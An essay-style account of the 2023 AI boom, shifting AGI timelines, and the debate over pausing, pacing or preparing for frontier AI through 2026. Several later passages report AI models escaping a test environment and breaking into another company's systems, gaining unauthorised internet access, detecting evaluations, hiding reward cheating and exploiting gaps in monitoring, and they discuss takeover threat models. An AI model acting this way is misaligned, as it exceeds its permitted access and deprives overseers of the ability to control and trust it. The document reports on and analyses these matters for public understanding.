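# The 2023 AI boom and the case for acting before change becomes hard to reverse

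## What happened in 2023 and why it changed expectations

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems that do work that normally requires human thought, such as translating, recognizing images or writing programs. Its current boom began in the mid-2010s, when researchers got large neural networks to work well, and sped up after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. During 2023, several of the field's best-known scientists cut their estimates of how long it would take to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Some of them concluded that preparation had to start at once, because certain effects of such systems might be very hard or impossible to undo. People still dispute that conclusion, though the events that led to it are mostly well documented.

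### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free website where anyone could type a question and get a fluent answer. On March 14, 2023, it released GPT-4, a much stronger model, which Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, used in its Bing search engine. Google released a rival called Bard, and Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, released Claude.

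Within eleven months of ChatGPT's release, both researchers and governments were publicly warning about the dangers of AI. On March 22 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the most advanced systems. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google at the start of May so that he could talk about the technology's dangers. At the end of that month hundreds of experts and executives signed a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI. In July Yoshua Bengio, whose standing in the field is similar to Hinton's, testified before the US Senate. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, and two days later the British government opened the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union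 in declaring that the most capable models could do serious and even catastrophic harm.

### How language models learn, and why more computing power helped

ChatGPT and GPT-4 are language models. A language model is a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the network at first produces gibberish. The training program then feeds it a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that could come next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the true next word. This is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program works out which way to nudge each parameter to make the penalty slightly smaller, nudges them all, and moves on to the next stretch. It does this over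 a large part of the text that people have put online.

Training a network to predict text can produce more than a good autocomplete, because the text includes chemistry textbooks, court rulings, working programs and detective novels, and a network that predicts the next line of a proof well must have learned something about proofs. A second, much smaller round of training turns the predictor into an assistant. People write examples of good answers and rank the network's attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to favor the answers they prefer. OpenAI made ChatGPT largely by adding this second step and a chat window to a kind of model it was already selling to software developers, so part of the public's surprise in late 2022 was a reaction to how the model was packaged.

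Specialists had been watching a different thing. In 2020 a team at OpenAI trained many models of different sizes and found that the average penalty fell along a smooth curve as they added computing power, provided they enlarged the network and the body of text to match. The curve was roughly

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the average penalty, C the computing power spent on training and C₀ a constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the penalty by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11 percent. The next factor of ten cuts another 11 percent. These are expensive gains, but they are predictable ones, and that mattered a good deal to anyone deciding whether to spend a hundred million dollars on a training run. OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's final penalty in advance from trial runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

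The curve covers only the penalty, so people couldn't use it to predict which exams a model at a given point would pass or whether the model could debug a program. Much of what startled people in 2023 involved abilities like these.

### What surprised specialists

Earlier successes in AI had been narrow. The program that beat the world champion at Go could only play Go, and translation needed a system built for translation. GPT-4 was a single system that OpenAI could test on dozens of exams written for people. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass, while the model behind the original ChatGPT had scored around the bottom tenth. GPT-4's ranking was probably too high. The researcher Eric Martínez later reworked the comparison and put it well below the top tenth, because OpenAI's reference group included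 many people who were retaking the exam after failing it. Exams are also an odd way to measure a machine, because examiners assume that a person who can answer the questions can also do the job. Even so, a jump this large between two models a few months apart was new.

Larger models also turned out to have abilities that nobody had designed, such as translating, adding numbers and explaining why a joke is funny. On some tasks, scores stayed near zero for model after model and then shot up. Researchers at Stanford argued in 2023 that at least some of these leaps came from how the tests were marked. If a sum has a ten-digit answer and only a fully correct answer counts, a model that gets each digit right half the time succeeds about once in a thousand tries. At 80 percent per digit it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent it succeeds 60 percent of the time. The underlying skill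 rises steadily while the score seems to leap. This is a good objection to the claim that new abilities arrive out of nowhere, but a person watching only the score still gets little warning.

Use of AI and investment in it also grew within months. ChatGPT passed 100 million users in two months, making it the fastest-growing consumer application up to that time. Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, to speed up its research. By early 2024, investors valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The forecasters reasoned that if AI improves predictably with more computing power, then a large increase in money for computing power is a reason to expect more improvement.

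### Two pioneers change their minds

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. For most of their careers, both had assumed that human-level AI was a problem for a later generation.

Hinton gave different interviewers somewhat different numbers. *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces his exchange with CBS in late March 2023. He said he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. Asked whether five years was a silly figure, he said he wouldn't completely rule it out, though he would have a few years earlier. In May he gave his earlier estimate as "30 to 50 years or even longer", in remarks quoted in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly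 about the dangers*. He told the broadcaster NPR that the time remaining was "maybe only five years", Musto reported for Fox News. These were conversational remarks about slightly different milestones, and the spread among them suggests that each is imprecise, but in all of them he expected advanced AI sooner than he once had.

"I have suddenly switched my views", Geoffrey Hinton said of whether machines would become more intelligent than people, in an interview excerpted by Fortune (2023). His reasons had less to do with what chatbots could do than with how computers compare with brains. He had spent decades trying to make computer models learn more as brains do, assuming that the brain's method was better. Only "very recently" did he come to think that the big models were "actually much better than the brain" (Fortune, 2023). By his estimate, GPT-4 had at most a trillion connections against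 the brain's hundred trillion, yet it held far more general knowledge than any single person. This suggested to him that its way of learning might be more efficient. He also argued that computer models can share what they learn in a way that people can't. A thousand identical copies of a network can each read different text and then pool the changes to their parameters, so that every copy has what any of them learned, while people have to rely on talking to each other.

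Both arguments are reasons to doubt that some special quality of brains stands in the way, but neither gives a date, so the number of years is a guess. Speaking to the BBC about machines, Hinton said, "Right now, they're not more intelligent than us, as far as I can tell", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI*.

Bengio's change was the larger one, and he explained it in more detail. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he moved his estimate for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He had argued in his papers that neural networks lacked some ingredient needed for what psychologists call system 2, which is slow and deliberate thinking, as opposed to the fast and intuitive system 1.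 ChatGPT made things up and contradicted itself, but it could usually produce at least the appearance of reasoning. GPT-4 was visibly better at it, and as far as Bengio could tell, nothing fundamental in the design had changed. OpenAI had probably just used more computing power and more or better data. If that alone was closing the gap, the missing ingredient might be smaller than he had thought, or might not be missing. He had also been working for two years on a method of his own that he hoped would close the rest of the gap.

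In a June 2023 list of questions and answers, Bengio still granted that "we are missing fundamental pieces". But he worried about the amount of money now going into finding them, and his 95 percent interval for superhuman intelligence began at five years. In his written testimony to the Senate, Bengio (2023) put human-level AI within two decades and possibly within a few years. He counted LeCun among those who had revised their estimates, though LeCun did not share the alarm.

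Bengio told Time that he and Hinton had arrived at much the same view "without talking to each other", and the magazine gave 5 to 20 years as both men's estimate. Their agreement is some evidence, but they came from the same research tradition and had watched the same two products come out, so they were not really independent. Their views carry more weight because both were departing from their own earlier statements, and Hinton had given up a job to speak. Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, reported in the same week of May that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought human-level AI could be "just a few years" away. His view doesn't have the same support, because although he may well have believed it, he was running a company that was trying to build such a system.

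Hinton's estimate later held fairly steady. In 2023 he gave 5 to 20 years for superintelligence, or 2028 to 2043. In April 2025 he gave 4 to 19 years, or 2029 to 2044. Although this range is one year later, PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* presented it as a significant acceleration.

### The Statement on AI Risk

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence so that people who agreed on little else could sign it.

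Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, along with more than a hundred professors of AI. So did the heads of the three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included Bill Gates, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers, the security expert Bruce Schneier, the astronomer Martin Rees and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben.

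Critics objected mainly to the company executives. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on the harms of existing AI systems, pointed out that some of the people warning about AI had spent billions building it. Others suspected that talk of extinction made the products look more powerful than they were and drew attention away from harm that was already happening. That suspicion is somewhat plausible for the executives but much less so for a hundred professors. It seems a more important limitation that the sentence contains no date, no probability and no action that anyone should take, so a signature is evidence that the signatory took the risk seriously but not of how soon they expected it.

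### What 2,778 researchers expected

The best evidence from 2023 about expectations of timing across the field, not just among its most famous researchers, is a survey. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the latest results in a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and a peer-reviewed version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues followed in October 2025.

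The team collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 in any of six leading AI research venues (five conferences and a journal). They found working email addresses for 18,459 of these people and got 2,778 responses. This 15 percent response rate is low, but about normal for a survey of this size. People already worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. To limit this bias, the team kept the invitation vague about the subject and offered everyone $50, after a pilot showed that payment brought in more responses. Only 7.6 percent of respondents had thought extensively about when AI might become smarter than people, which suggests the sample wasn't full of enthusiasts.

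The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, which Grace and colleagues define as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continued without major disruption. Each of the 1,714 people who got the question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year when the average curve crosses 50 percent.

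Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for a 10 percent chance moved from 2029 to 2027. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during the fourteen months between the two surveys. The thirteen-year shift is large compared with earlier changes. The first survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, drew 352 responses and used the same definition. Its 50 percent date was 2061, so the forecast had moved by only one year over the six years to 2022, despite steady progress in AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a different team's survey from late 2019, which also gave a date of 2060.

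Even so, the field's forecasts were far from Bengio's. He put at least a 90% probability on the window from 2028 to 2043, while his colleagues' average forecast gave less than a 50% chance by 2043.

The forecasts for specific, nearer tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both years, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. It is a bit odd that people who had just watched a chatbot write working code revised the distant, abstract milestone by thirteen years and the concrete ones by only one. The events of 2023 may have changed researchers' general sense of how fast AI was progressing more than their views on any particular problem.

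Respondents were divided on what this would mean. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. The median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent, and between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put it at 10 percent or more. Seventy percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Respondents were also split on the speed of progress. Thirty-five percent would have felt most optimistic with slower progress, 38 percent with faster progress, and the rest with the current rate.

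### Tasks, occupations and a gap of 69 years

Grace and colleagues also asked 774 people when every *occupation* would become fully automatable, again meaning when it would be feasible for machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2116.

| Survey | Every task (50% date) | Every occupation (50% date) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
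| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could be left over, so the date for automating every occupation should be no later than the date for every task. In all three surveys it is more than sixty years later. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the answers, taken literally, would mean that machines become better than people at everything, including AI research, and the world then makes little use of this for generations.

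Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest some possible causes. Before the occupations question, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about the hardest case, they would probably give a later answer. Only the tasks question included the instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed. The word "occupation" may also make people think of physical work, or of the slow process of firms replacing workers, even though the question's wording excludes that process.

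A smaller change in wording also affected the answers. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and the other half were given fixed years and asked for probabilities. For the tasks question, the 50 percent date was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second.

This suggests that most respondents had no date in mind before the survey and worked one out on the spot, based in large part on how the question was asked. The year 2047 is therefore a poor estimate of when anything will happen, since an equally reasonable question to the same population gives 2116. AI Impacts acknowledges this in its summary, which reports a drop of one to five decades since 2022, depending on the question.

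The change between 2022 and 2023 is more reliable. The wording stayed the same, so any bias it introduces should affect both years and roughly cancel. Respondents from the two conferences covered in 2022 held much the same views as those from the four new venues, so the wider sample doesn't explain the shift. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. I would be more careful with the occupations column. Its date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 for no obvious reason, so some of the 48-year fall that followed may just be a reversal of that move.

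### The argument that came out of 2023

By the end of the year a line of reasoning had taken shape behind the letters, testimonies and summits. It has four premises, although the fourth is really a conclusion from the other three:

1. AI capabilities are growing fast.
2. Some of the consequences would be hard to reverse, meaning that people could undo them only at great cost or after a long delay.
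3. Protective measures take time. Between the first draft of a law or the start of a research program and the day it has any effect there is a lead time, often of years.
4. Therefore action must begin before the harm is visible.

Suppose a safety law takes four years from first draft to enforcement, and the harm it addresses becomes too hard to undo two years after it is first unmistakable. A government that waits for the harm before drafting the law will finish two years late. If the law takes only one year, the government can wait, and it will write a better law because it has seen what went wrong. The case for acting early therefore depends on whether the law takes longer than the time available to undo the harm, not on fast growth alone.

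VentureBeat's *A mayday call for artificial intelligence* connected the revised timelines to this argument in May 2023, noting that companies and governments could have prepared during the 30 to 50 years that Hinton had once expected. With only five to twenty years, a slow legislature may already be late. For the second premise, Hinton proposed a specific mechanism. He told a conference covered by MIT Sloan that a capable system would work out that gaining more control helps with almost any other goal, and people who have lost control to such a system may not be able to take it back. That was a conjecture about future machines, and neither the exam results nor the 2023 survey tested it.

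People who accepted the argument still disagreed about what to do. Hinton thought the danger was "close enough that we ought to be working very hard right now" (Fortune, 2023). In the same week, he called a pause in development "utterly unrealistic" because he believed China would continue if the United States stopped. He wanted development to continue, with comparable resources going into safety.

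## The case for slowing or stopping frontier AI

Other people alarmed by the events of 2023 thought the extra safety resources Hinton wanted would not be enough. Money does little to shorten the time a safety experiment, an audit or a law takes, and they expected stronger models to arrive first. They saw time as the scarce resource, and thought the way to get more of it was to slow work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given point.

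### The 2023 letter and its signatories

The best-known early statement of this view is the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Nine days later, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute added that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market.

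The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", called for a pause mainly because laboratories were racing to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". It also objected that a few unelected executives were deciding questions that belonged to everyone, such as which jobs to automate. OpenAI had recently written that the leading developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models, and the letter argued that this point had come.

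The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, checked by outside auditors, to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Governments would meanwhile set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and make developers liable for harm. The institute did not name anyone to decide whether the safety rules were good enough, and nobody had a method for showing that a large model met such a standard. Read literally, its condition could have prolonged the pause for years. In 2025 the institute called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and stated its condition more explicitly. The ban would remain until there was broad scientific consensus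 that developers could build superintelligence safely, and strong public support.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, did not sign the letter, because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. In an essay for TIME a week later, he argued that if anyone built a superhuman AI with anything like the methods of 2023, the most likely result was the death of everyone on Earth. Researchers had taken more than sixty years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of that time, and he guessed that making a superhuman system safe could easily take half as long. He also argued that researchers could not learn from failure, as scientists usually do, because the first failure would kill everyone. He therefore wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and wanted states to be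 willing to bomb a data center that broke the rule.

If Yudkowsky's premises are right, his conclusion follows fairly directly, since thirty years of research can't be done in six months. His most important premise is that the first serious failure would also be the last. If smaller failures come first, people can learn from them, and a shorter slowdown becomes more useful. However, lessons from weak systems may not apply to much stronger ones.

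A student and a recent graduate of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used interviews and questionnaires to ask 37 expert signatories why they had signed the letter calling for a pause. Most agreed with its spirit, but many neither expected nor advocated a pause, and many were not mainly worried about extinction. They talked about convincing falsehoods, job losses too fast for society to absorb, and the power of a few companies. All of them believed companies were developing and releasing advanced AI at an inappropriate and potentially very dangerous speed. Some hoped the letter would give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, and others hoped it would alert regulators or the public.

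The study covered 37 of more than 30,000 signatories, too few to estimate what share wanted an actual pause. It does show that the number of signatures is a poor measure of support for one.

### From pausing to pacing

By 2026, people inside the leading companies were making a similar argument. In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, each generation of AI systems develops a better one with little or no human contribution. Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development.

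In late July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number later passed 1,300. They argued that their employers might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools to coordinate a slowdown did not exist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

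The signatories included Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Much as in 2023, they did not all want the same thing. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement, which came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. In *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

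Amodei went further in September and asked the industry to slow down now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons: AI's growing contribution to its own development, and the break-in, at the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents, with more ability and no better behavior, could take over much of the internet's machinery. His plan has three steps:

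1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

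Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Amodei still thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so he compared studying them for such dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes that even one or two extra years of this work could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is reasonable for laboratory research but weaker against the rest of the 2023 letter. Even without advanced models to study, governments could have spent those three years creating regulators and ways to inspect data centers, and in July 2026 employees of the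 frontier companies were still asking for such tools.

Paul Christiano made the most urgent version of the case in November. He helped invent the training method in which people rank a model's answers, later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. In three lectures, he described a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth and people can no longer stop them. He thought the odds would be roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) sets out the lectures in full.

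His reasoning starts with the speed of AI progress. AI systems had produced a burst of new mathematics in October, and the evaluation group METR had found that progress at Anthropic was accelerating. He reasons that if AI systems made similar advances in AI research, systems far better than people at almost everything might exist within a year. He also worries about how developers train these systems. Training rewards high scores, some models learn to get them by cheating, and when developers penalize the cheating, the models sometimes learn to hide it better.

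*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length an interview in which Christiano said that slowing down in the middle of such an acceleration would mean giving up a great deal. A company might build a dangerous model and decide to hold it back, but someone could still steal or leak it. Its managers and regulators might also not notice the danger in time to make any decision. He therefore wants companies to pause early, stopping work on better algorithms until their security and their control over the models are good enough for them to stop later, when stopping matters most.

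Christiano acknowledges that no quantitative model supports his numbers and that someone else might say 10 or 90 percent. The argument about security doesn't depend much on them, because a company that can't protect a dangerous model from theft can't safely delay its release, whether the model arrives in one year or in ten. But the dates do matter for his claim that the pause should start now.

These people are asking for three different things: a stop, pacing, and the ability to pace. Suppose a laboratory is ready to train its next model in March. Under a stop, it does not train the model until some condition holds, however long that takes. Under pacing, it might train the model in June, after evaluators have checked its safeguards, and would wait for similar checks before training the following one. If governments only build the ability to pace, the laboratory goes ahead in March while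 officials prepare the inspections and legal powers that would let them delay a later model.

Yudkowsky wants to stop frontier AI development, and in 2023 the Future of Life Institute wanted to stop it for a limited time. Amodei wants to pace it, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The July signatories asked only for the ability to pace, so it is a misreading to cite them as a thousand insiders demanding a pause. Christiano proposes stopping only one part of the work. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but seems to have meant something weaker than any of these. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would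 not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test.

### Objections and replies

Any slowdown needs a way to catch violators. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI studies AI risk for the US government, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty is a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He added that the United States has no technology to confirm that China has stopped. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert says a limit on the frontier would be hard to define in the first place, because nobody can measure where the frontier is.

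Supporters reply that few companies can train a frontier model and that a training run needs an enormous data center, which is hard to hide. This argument works quite well for a limit on computing power but badly for a limit on better algorithms, which a small team can find without a conspicuous building. Evaluators inside the company could notice such research, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A law could require American companies to admit these evaluators, but nobody has a comparable arrangement for China.

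Politicians' most common objection to a slowdown is that Chinese companies would overtake American ones. Amodei shares the worry. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to protect models better against theft, so that American companies have a lead and can use some of it to work on safety. A six-month delay would leave them ahead if their lead is a year, but not if it is three months. Christiano answers that racing without good security doesn't preserve the lead either, since China could steal the result.

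The answer about theft is a good one, but the export controls in Amodei's plan, which make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, also give China a reason to distrust any joint slowdown. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. President Trump also rejected the slowdown, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The two governments did agree later that month on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it does not limit training in either country.

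A more technical objection is that AI capabilities could jump when a pause ends. Manufacturers would keep making chips during the pause, and laboratories could then use all the accumulated computing power at once. Suppose that the largest possible training run grows fourfold each year and that every laboratory stops for one year. The next run can then be four times larger than the last. On the curve from 2020 described earlier, this multiplies the average penalty for wrong predictions by 4^−0.05, or about 0.93, a drop of roughly 7 percent in a single step. The new model is no stronger than the one the laboratories would have had by then without a pause, but they have skipped the models in between, in which researchers might have seen early signs of trouble.

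Research can accumulate in the same way. When Anthropic delayed a large training run in November, it continued its smaller-scale research, and Amodei acknowledged that this would recover part of the lost time. Supporters of a slowdown can reply that regulators could raise a limit gradually or restrict the growth of computing power. Christiano's pause would also keep better algorithms from accumulating. The objection is therefore strongest against a short stop of fixed length, such as six months, and has little force against steady but slower progress.

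Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, replies that existing models would remain available and that science and business have barely begun to use them. This only partly answers the objection, because if a cure depends on a stronger model, patients would wait for it about as long as the pause lasted, and some of them would die. Supporters of slowing down accept such losses because they weigh them against a loss they believe would be permanent. The harm from waiting would be small if the delay lasted six weeks, but a thirty-year delay would deny most people now alive most of the benefits.

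Finally, critics suspect the companies' motives. After Anthropic's June post, the blogger Manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, found it "pretty convenient" for a company with billions in revenue to want its competitors to pause. As a test of sincerity, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), proposed that the laboratory with the best model agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else may. The frontier would then stay where it is and the leader would gain no further advantage. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down. He argued that Anthropic was doing the opposite of his proposal by using its best model for its own research and restricting others.

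Part of the suspicion was that Amodei wrote his September essay to promote Anthropic's coming sale of shares. His announcement that the company would delay training came on November 30, eleven days after the shares began trading, so it can't have helped to sell them. Employees of companies behind the leaders, including Meta and Thinking Machines, also signed the July statement, although a freeze in the ranking would hurt them. Howard's test is still fair. Outside evaluators would not stop a leading company from using its best model to extend its lead. The legal "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement that Amodei proposed in November might prevent this if they also applied to Anthropic.

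### What the laboratories did

No laboratory paused in response to the 2023 letter. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) reported on it, and Musk, its most famous signatory, announced his own AI company that July. Companies had a clear incentive not to pause because, as Rodriguez points out, a company that waits gives its rivals time to release something better and win over its customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI revised its safety rules to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

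In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work after finding that Astra, its next model, was extremely good at hacking. It was also still dealing with the Hugging Face break-in. It suspended the training that prepared its newest models for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. During this time it tightened security and ran more safety tests. The testers found that about half the time Astra could detect that it was being tested, which makes good behavior in a test much less informative. According to Rodriguez, they told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe. OpenAI released it anyway.

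OpenAI's next pause was broader and shorter. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped both reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and the internal use of its frontier models. It restarted them on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and several ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI closed before resuming. This progress in 11 days is some evidence that laboratories could use extra time productively.

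It is less clear how complete the repairs were. On October 22 METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had also halted the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of September because its researchers raised safety concerns.

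Anthropic put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, from November until at least January. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei said the company had decided to meet a higher standard of safety before training its next generation of models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes how Anthropic is using the time. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to safety, security and monitoring, and more than a hundred other employees are following them. The company is also training sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal.

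A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence could become, but they did not announce a matching delay. In each of the 2026 pauses, one company paused only its own work, whereas the Future of Life Institute had asked for a verifiable pause by all companies. A six-week delay doesn't show that a company would accept one long enough to lose its position. Anthropic's delay was still in effect in early December, and Amodei has said the company will extend it if he is not satisfied with its security by January.

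## The case for preparing now, with rules that tighten as capabilities grow

Governments can also gain time without slowing AI developers by preparing earlier. It takes years to draft a law, hire inspectors and learn how to test a model, and officials can start all of this before anyone agrees on when dangerous models will arrive. Supporters of this approach want legislators to write the costly requirements in advance but have them take effect only when AI systems reach stated levels of ability.

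### A plan without a date

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known version of this plan. Its 25 authors posted a first draft in October 2023 and published the final paper in *Science* the following May. They included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and four researchers at Chinese universities.

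They asked governments to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical fields within that decade or the next, but they did not forecast a year. Their evidence on speed was the growth in what goes into AI. Each year, spending on training the best models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these make each year's largest training run worth about ten of the previous year's (3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5). The large companies also had enough cash to scale up their latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times. If spending triples every year, it grows a hundredfold in a little over four years and a thousandfold in a little over six, so a shortage of money was unlikely to stop the growth before about 2028.

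These figures measure how fast the effort was growing, which is only indirect evidence of what the resulting models could do. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that AI systems at the time lacked important abilities and that nobody knew how long developing them would take.

They mainly argue that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. They did not quantify either harm, and the argument is more convincing for some measures than for others. They wanted governments to register frontier systems, monitor the use of supercomputers, protect whistleblowers and place auditors inside companies from the start of a model's development. If AI then stalled, fairly little would be wasted. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the most capable systems, restrict what they may do on their own, and halt their development. Using those powers on a harmless technology would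 be a serious mistake.

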